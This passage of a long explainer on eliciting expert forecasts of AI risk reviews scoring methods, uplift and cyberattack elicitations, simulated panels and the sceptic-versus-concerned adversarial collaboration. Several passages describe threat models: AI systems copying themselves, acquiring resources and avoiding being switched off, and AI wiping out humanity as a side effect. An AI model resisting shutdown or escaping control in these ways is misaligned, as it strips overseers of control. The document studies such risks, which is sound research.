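| Company revenue | Low, though it reflects how much people use AI | Weeks to months | Yes, if she is an employee or investor |
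| Counts of incidents and attacks | Moderate | 3 to 12 months | Rarely, unless she helps compile them |
| Results of uplift trials | Highest of the six | Months to years | Only if she works on the trial |
| Passage of laws | Low for what AI can do, moderate for how governments will respond | Months | Rarely |

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system helps people with a task that an attacker would need to do. These trials come closest because they test one of the steps that lead to harm, but they are too rare to supply ten questions. Training compute is the weakest candidate. If a developer doesn't publish the figure, the organisers have to score experts against an outsider's estimate, which may be wrong.

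Laws cause a different problem, because whether a parliament passes a bill is a yes-or-no question. Hanea and Nane say that organisers shouldn't mix such questions with ones about continuous quantities. Scoring yes-or-no answers also takes many more seeds, and the model's standard software doesn't support it. The targets can have the same problem, since "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100?" is also a yes-or-no question. To use the classical model in its usual form, organisers would have to ask for a quantity instead, such as the number of deaths from AI-assisted attacks over ten years.

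### Five model questions

The questions below are for a panel that meets in January 2027. The insurer, the trial and the expert are imaginary.

| Question | Expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles |
|---|---|
| What will be the highest score published on the Remote Labor Index by 30 June 2027? | 45%, 60%, 82% |
| What will Epoch AI give as the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of June 2027? | $140 billion, $220 billion, $400 billion |
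| Of the ransomware claims that a partner insurer received in 2026 from European Union firms with fewer than 250 employees, what percentage ended in a ransom payment? | 10%, 24%, 45% |
| In a trial due to report in May 2027, by how many percentage points will access to an AI system raise the share of novices who complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks? | −4, 9, 30 |
| How many laws about AI will American states enact in the first half of 2027, as counted by the National Conference of State Legislatures? | 60, 110, 200 |

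The insurance question relies on unpublished data about a past year, so the organisers need to watch the experts answer it and keep the insurer's staff off the panel. The trial question allows negative answers because an AI system can mislead people. The last question uses a count across all states, partly because quantiles work badly for small numbers.

A real study would need at least ten more questions. Some could come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members have already made forecasts about companies' valuations and hiring, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. As those questions resolve, the panellists will build a track record without having to answer new ones.

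### When the pace of progress changes

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

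Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. Leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The test is now nearly useless as a source of seed questions, because a score of 100% leaves no further gains to predict.

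An expert who expected jumps like these would have scored well in 2026, but it's hard to tell whether she understood the technology or always guesses high. Experts could also have identical records so far but use different rules to forecast, because more than one rule fits the past scores. The Remote Labor Index will reach about 80% in 13 months if it gains as many percentage points as it did over the last 13, but about 95% if the odds of success multiply by the same factor again.

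A shared cause can also give a good expert a terrible score. Suppose eight of ten seeds depend on the overall pace of AI progress. An expert thinks there is a 5% chance that progress will be so fast that all eight answers exceed her 95% quantiles, and progress turns out to be that fast. If one of the other two answers is below her median and the other is above, the standard formula gives her a statistical accuracy of about 1 in 40 million, even though only one unlikely event surprised her.

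Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, calculates how much information such questions lose. In his model, if the surprises on every pair of seeds have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds carries more information than about 15 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about seven. In his simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. He also examined three social science studies and estimated that their 18 to 21 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though his conclusions about individual experts depended on how he modelled the dependence.

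Calleo proposes corrected scores that penalise experts less for surprises that affect several questions at once. Organisers of an AI study should probably use them, but the correction can't show whether an expert who correctly predicted the pace of AI progress had good reasons. Varied seed questions help more with that. Ransom payments and state laws depend much less on the next model's abilities than benchmark scores do, so if only a few questions are about capabilities, an expert is less likely to pass through one lucky guess about progress.

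### What the track records show

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked superforecasters and specialists about the near future and about threats to humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
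|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did clearly better here, but they did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median specialist 600,000. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters on all of these questions, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate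 on climate. The specialists in the two fields may have been different people, so this doesn't prove that any one person was too optimistic about technology in general. But scoring a panel only on AI questions couldn't rule out such general optimism.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Organisers could score both rules alongside the panel, because an expert's good score is weak evidence of expertise if extending the trend would have scored at least as well.

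Forecasters who were more accurate on the tournament's short-run questions don't seem to lean towards either high or low estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and the various long-run estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Performance weights would therefore probably not have consistently raised or lowered the tournament's risk estimates. They could still have changed the result a lot, because the classical model often gives all the weight to one or two people. If accuracy is unrelated to people's views on extinction, choosing the most accurate person is much like picking an extinction estimate at random.

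Nobody yet knows the right answers for 2100, so these correlations don't show that forecasting skill stops helping over long periods. Skilled people may disagree because there is little evidence. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%. After the 2030 questions resolve, the institute can compare accuracy over about three years with accuracy over eight years.

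Todd's October 2026 scoring of recent AI forecasts shows how much a forecaster's record depends on when they made the forecasts. Of his forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, three had outcomes inside his ranges or on course to be, and two were far too low. If those were 90% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 8% of the time, so this record isn't bad enough to show poor calibration at the usual 5% level. The two misses also share a cause, the faster progress since 2024. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. Weights based on his earlier answers would underrate him now.

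The topic of the seed questions matters too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, by Todd's figures. A forecaster writing in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, also predicted benchmark scores that were somewhat too high and revenue that was much too low for the end of 2025. Both would have looked too bullish on seed questions about benchmarks and too bearish on ones about revenue.

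Todd also finds that the leaders of AI companies came closer than most other groups and were only slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If an organiser weighted a panel's experts by their performance on capability questions alone, much of the weight could go to executives with a financial stake in the answer.

### Whether a failed seed question should count

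Predicting a catastrophe takes more than predicting what AI systems will be able to do. For a catastrophe to happen, someone also has to misuse a system or lose control of it, and the defences have to fail. Two experts could therefore agree on every benchmark score for the next three years and still give chances of extinction that differ a hundredfold.

In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke dismisses the general version of this objection. He calls the claim that seeds can't represent targets "just a bald assumption" and wants critics to look at the evidence. For AI catastrophe there is very little evidence either way, so the assumption that skill on seeds carries over to targets is equally unsupported.

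His argument works better for experts who fail the test. People who give ranges that are too narrow on some questions tend to do so on others, as the scrambled-panel tests showed. If the truth falls outside an expert's 90% ranges on eight of 15 varied questions, that is good reason to doubt her when she is nearly certain about extinction, whether she puts it at 0.01% or 90%. Passing gives much less reason to trust her, because the seed questions did not cover the steps between a capable system and a disaster.

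For catastrophe questions, organisers should use seeds to screen out badly calibrated experts and give equal weight to everyone who passes. They should first correct the scores for shared causes, because otherwise one surprise could remove most of the panel. They should also publish the result both with and without the screen. Full performance weights make more sense for quantities such as ransomware losses, where the seeds and the targets are the same kind of thing. Colson and Cooke warn that reviewers will reject the weights if they don't believe the seeds are relevant. Relevance is much easier to defend for ransom payments than for extinction.

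Researchers could also measure how quickly forecasting skill fades as questions become less familiar. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises this issue for AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions but may do worse on other kinds. The same experiment would work for people. A panel could answer sets of increasingly unfamiliar questions, such as next quarter's benchmark scores, next year's attacks and the damage from such attacks in five years. If the people who did best on the first set did no better than the rest on the second, there would be little reason to give their answers more weight on even less familiar questions.

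## Estimating harm from AI capabilities: cyberattacks, biology and panels of language models

Benchmark scores make weak seed questions for catastrophe panels, but experts can still use them as evidence. A developer may know that its system solves a certain security puzzle, while a regulator wants to know how many more break-ins that ability will cause. No measurement connects the puzzle result to the number of break-ins, so several groups have asked experts to estimate how one affects the other.

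### SaferAI's pilot

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, studied one step of a cyberattack on a large American company, in which a criminal group makes and deploys malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI. The researchers told cybersecurity experts the hardest task that an AI system could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and asked for the group's chance of success with that system's help. They asked this for each of five tasks, ranked in difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them.

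Of the 20 people invited, nine attended a two-hour online workshop, including one of the paper's authors. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read about it and answer privately, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise their answers. Two people left after the first hour. The organisers excluded two of the others, who had misread the question, which left seven people's answers on the first two tasks and five on the last three. The table gives the average final answers.

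| Hardest task the AI system solves | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The two groups started close together and ended 34 points apart. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that contest puzzles are too tidy to be good evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use such a system well. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a task was to how closely it resembled a real network.

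Within each group, the final answers on the hardest task were at most five points apart, so a client who saw only one group would have concluded that experts agree. The discussions may have caused the split between the groups, but the members may also have held different views from the start. The groups' private answers already differed by about 16 points on the second task, after a single five-minute discussion.

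Some participants also felt inclined to raise their answer with each task because the tasks went from easy to hard. Answers should usually rise anyway, since a system that can solve harder tasks should usually be more helpful, so we can't tell from these data how much of the rise came from the ordering. Organisers could measure the effect of the ordering by starting half the panel on the hardest task.

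The experts also asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the system solved the task once or every time. Murray and colleagues concluded that more contest puzzles wouldn't settle the disagreement, and recommended measuring the steps of an attack more directly, for example with uplift trials.

### Nine attack models and one human panel

SaferAI's larger study, published in December 2025, gave experts more time and a fuller description of the attack. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Superforecasters ran the discussion between the two rounds. SaferAI had built nine models, covering attacks from amateur phishing to state espionage, but the human panel worked only on ransomware at small firms. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied estimates for all nine models.

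The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A step that already succeeds 60% of the time can become at most 1.67 times as likely to succeed, while the number of attackers can rise tenfold. The estimate of total harm therefore depends heavily on the quantities, which experts disagree about most.

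The organisers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they might if they respected their colleagues' judgment. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. It seems that some experts took the disagreement into account and others didn't, though the correlations don't show who was right.

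One expert apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave an estimate three times lower. Another gave the same answer on one quantity for every level of AI ability. Either answer could reflect a real belief, but mistakes are likely when each person gives 50 sets of estimates. A form that flagged such answers immediately would let the expert correct or explain them.

The language model's estimates implied that the best AI systems of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine attack models and lowered it in the other two. Murray and colleagues trace the decreases partly to the language model's belief that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to the shape of its ranges. Their software calculates the mean of a quantity as:

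(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some loss has a lowest value of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100, which gives an expected loss of 23.3. If the language model raises the most likely value by a fifth, to 12, but narrows the range to between 8 and 16, the expected loss falls by almost half, to 12.

SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage and considers the results more useful for setting priorities. But the problem with the ranges can affect priorities too, because it lowers the estimates most for attacks whose baselines have long upper tails.

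### What a dangerous test result would mean for worms

A computer worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit, studied worms that destroy or lock data. They ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They estimate that of the two worst worms of 2017, WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

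They asked respondents to imagine a test showing that AI access lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers, working full-time for three months, produce the rare, very powerful kind of software exploit that such worms need. By default, respondents also had to assume that anyone could download the AI system and that it had no safeguards.

Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first wave in July and August 2025, and thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered the second that winter. Everyone received a 16-page briefing that left out the authors' own estimates. Respondents didn't discuss their answers. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the report.

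Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk in two ways. In their model, they multiplied the ability of each class of attacker to launch a worm by its willingness to do so, calculated the chance that at least one class would attack, and multiplied that chance by the damage. They also asked respondents directly about the total risk.

In the model, the imagined test result would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. In the direct answers, the median chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The expected yearly damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold in those answers, to tens of billions of dollars.

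Both methods indicate that the risk would rise substantially, but each is only a loose check on the other. The model covers only the first major attack, and Halstead and Righetti supplied its damage figures themselves. Respondents also disagreed widely about how willing governments would be to launch a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that two policies would reduce the risk. A developer could keep the system on its own servers with safeguards against misuse, or it could give trusted defenders four months with the system before releasing it to everyone. Respondents largely disagreed about how much either would help. They expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, and several doubted that four months would be long enough.

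The median expert expected the imagined test result by 2031 and the median superforecaster by 2029. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a 2026 model, then showed a dramatic improvement in exploit development. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They don't think the condition has been met, because when they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it.

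### What it would mean for epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) used a similar design with more people. Its 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated this chance under 13 hypothetical AI capabilities and under several safeguards.

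| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard would keep leading models on developers' servers and protect them against users who try to trick them into helping. The other would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. The experts' median estimates implied that the two together would remove almost 90% of the increase. The experts were judging a hypothetical policy that worked across the major economies, so the figure doesn't apply to the weaker protections that exist now.

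Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 already did so in April 2025. Because this happened earlier than expected, organisers need to ask the experts again rather than assume that their conditional estimate of 1.5% is now their estimate of the risk. An expert who imagines AI matching virologists years early may also imagine faster progress in everything else, and raise her conditional estimate for that reason.

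### Checking the forecasters against a trial

At least one experiment has tested forecasts by experts on AI and biology. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a trial in mid-2025 in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other also had language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's earlier predictions of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

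| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts. However, the sample included only 17 of them, and the differences between forecaster groups were not statistically significant. The trial was also small for such a rare outcome. If its groups were nearly equal in size, only five novices succeeded without language models and four with them. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13% with language models, so it contradicts the median forecast of 27% but can't rule out that the models doubled novices' chances.

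The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.7%.

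This is a modest response to such different results, but it may be reasonable. Laboratory skill is only one thing an attacker needs, and people already expected AI to improve. Resolving the uncertainty about one step, even one that seemed important, may still leave much uncertainty about the total risk.

### Language models as panellists

SaferAI's nine attack models needed thousands of estimates, too many for a human panel. SaferAI therefore gave a language model descriptions of five imaginary specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. On the ransomware model, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the rise in total damage it predicted was much smaller, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. For some quantities, it also predicted less uplift from a more capable AI system, contrary to its instructions.

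Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They first hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark and asked five simulated specialists to estimate it from the other systems' scores and descriptions. Across three benchmarks, the two models' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

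The highest correlations partly reflect differences between kinds of task. The BountyBench benchmark has separate scores for finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws, and AI systems did far better at repairing flaws than at finding them. Guessing the average score for each kind of task is enough to give a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

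The simulated specialists' plausibility ranges were less reliable than their best guesses, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals. They also found that the choice of language model mattered more than the choice of simulated specialist. In the ransomware exercise, different specialists on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round and by just 0.5 points after exchanging summaries, so five such specialists provide closer to one independent opinion than to five.

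### Comparing the models with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then reran three human studies. On SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from group A by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 therefore differed from group B by at least 11.6 points on average, so whether it matched the human estimates depends on which small group it is compared with.

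For the ransomware study, both models' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. The table gives the medians for the most capable AI system.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (the product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

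The human answers imply six times as many attempts as without AI, and Opus 4.1's imply 79 times as many. The written reasons don't explain the gap. Both language models' reasons included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated criminal market, but their estimates were very different.

The reasons were more useful on another question, which asked for the average ransom over all successful attacks. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. On each model, four of the five simulated specialists started from 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. The human panel had used $550,000, as intended, although the wording arguably favoured the language models' reading. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, every simulated specialist started within 6% of $550,000. An expert who multiplied the two figures would get about a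 third of the baseline, so the odd human answer in SaferAI's study may have been a misreading of this kind.

The second round made this mistake worse for Opus 4.1. Its one specialist with the intended interpretation lowered its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 after receiving the others' much lower answers. The corresponding GPT-5.1 specialist kept its answer and suggested the correct reason for the difference. Simulated panels, like human Delphi panels, can evidently move towards a mistaken majority.

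The third rerun used the 2019 ice-sheet elicitation. In the higher-warming scenario, both models' medians for 2050 were about 6.5 cm of sea-level rise, roughly half the human median of 12 cm. Lorenz and Fritz describe the panels as similar over short horizons, which seems to understate this gap. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study appeared before the models' training ended, so their training data may have included it.

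Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 satellite-era observations from after 2018, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. The new data covered at most six years and showed ice losses close to the earlier trend. A panel should respond to new evidence, but nobody yet knows whether such a large reduction was justified, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that it was.

### Why agreement with experts is not accuracy

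Language models learn from the same reports that experts read, so they can easily share the experts' mistakes. In the laboratory trial, a simulated panel that exactly reproduced the 77 forecasters' median would have received a perfect score for agreement with them, but its prediction of a 27% success rate with language models would have been 22 percentage points too high.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. If a language model's estimate of the number of attackers is far higher than the human panel's, the model may be wrong about the criminal market, or the humans may have underestimated AI again. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says calibration against known answers remains unresolved, and that human groups differ so much that even the human baseline is uncertain. The benchmark tests compare estimates with known answers, but predicting one AI system's score from twenty others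 is much easier than predicting how criminals will behave.

Newer models may do better. Organisers could test them on the same seed questions as human experts, as long as the answers appear after the models' training ends.

Simulated panels are already useful for finding faulty questions. Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the ransomware study took about 11 minutes per model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. At that price, organisers can test every draft question before recruiting anyone and rewrite any whose answers fall into separate clusters, as the answers to the ransom question did.

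## When experts still disagree: persuasion tournaments, adversarial collaboration and reporting the spread

Rewriting a question settles a disagreement only if the experts interpreted it differently. Two groups of forecasters have agreed on what would count as an AI catastrophe, argued about it for weeks or months, and still given very different probabilities. The organiser then has to find out why the experts disagree and decide whether to combine their estimates.

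### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate and related subjects. They forecast alone in the first of four stages and later worked in mixed teams. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave anyone with a strong argument an incentive to share it.

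Organisers in 2022 could not pay forecasters for accuracy about 2100, because the outcomes were still unknown. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed reciprocal scoring for such questions, and the tournament used it. Each forecaster predicts another group's answers and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects that group to look for the most accurate answer, her best strategy is to do the same. The organisers can pay her immediately, but they may be rewarding a mistake that both groups share.

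The table shows the median estimates for AI. "Catastrophe" here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, with the widest gap on AI. Neither group materially changed the other's estimates in four months of discussion. The two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-run questions, so their track records don't settle which group to believe.

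### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk, because they had dozens of other questions to answer. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and decide in advance what evidence would change their minds.

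Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) chose 22 participants for the project reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The organisers expected the 11 concerned participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

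The project lasted eight weeks, during which the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy for at least a million years.

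| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI progress (GPT-4 had come out just before the project began). Only one cited a better understanding of a point in the debate, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

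### The search for cruxes

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and hour-long forecasts on four. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened.

Resolving an ideal crux would close the whole gap between two people's forecasts. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and Bob at 40%, but they agree that the chance is 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about the growth, which Alice considers 1% likely and Bob 44%. By 2030 they would know whether the growth had happened, and they would hold nearly the same view about catastrophe.

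The participants found nothing like this. The best crux was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The table shows the forecasts of the median pair on this question, code-named Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
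|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22%. The expected gap is then about 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points, only one point less than before. On the logarithmic measure the researchers used, the crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

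If testers found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does, and Yael would become less worried if testers didn't find the abilities.

Resolving some cruxes would probably widen the gap between the two groups, because each would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. Among questions resolving by 2030, the concerned group would learn most from whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, halved their own estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would not react to this at all. Sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster had come to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

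Progress in AI's abilities would change participants' forecasts surprisingly little. Sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, while the concerned group gave it 10%. Participants predicted that such a success would leave their forecasts close to where they already were, with the median sceptic at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. Faster American economic growth and mandatory testing of AI systems would not change the forecast of the median member of either group.

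These results depend on people's guesses about how they would react to events, and the guesses weren't very stable. One question described two hypothetical AI disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. If this happened, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% in ten-minute forecasts. In hour-long forecasts, the figure was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any disasters. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their views only slightly, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had started to take notice.

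### Similar fears on different timetables

The groups were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
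| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. Much of the convergence between the groups comes from defining catastrophe more widely than existential catastrophe. Their estimates of the risk before 2100 differ by a factor of less than five under the wider definition, compared with more than a hundred for existential catastrophe.

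Both groups also expected powerful AI this century. The median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450, and three of them said it would never happen.

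In follow-up interviews, sceptics said they expected long timelines because machines might remain clumsy in the physical world, a few important tasks might still need people, and societies might decide not to use what they had built. Many also doubted that an AI system would have any reason to kill everyone. The concerned group replied that an AI system could act through people and computer networks without robots, and that it might wipe out humanity as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else.

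### Why the gap lasts

Lack of engagement seems an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. After 80 hours of work, most sceptics could accurately list the concerned group's main arguments, and the concerned group could do the same for the sceptics' arguments. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first point, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

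That omission may be important, because the two sides start from opposite assumptions and could reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed about every step. Suppose five things each have a 50% chance of going wrong. Someone who thinks humanity dies out only if all five go wrong gets a risk of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, while someone who thinks humanity survives only if all five go right gets a risk of about 97%.

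The participants clearly started with different prior beliefs, so even in theory debate would not necessarily remove such differences. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by Robert Aumann, which says that perfectly rational people can't knowingly disagree if they started with the same prior beliefs. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. No fact about AI before 2030 shows which comparison is right.

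The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. One commenter on the institute's summary asked whether concerned people reason this way about everything or only about AI. If only about AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record counts against the prediction. Organisers could test whether concerned people reason this way more generally by asking the same people about unrelated subjects.

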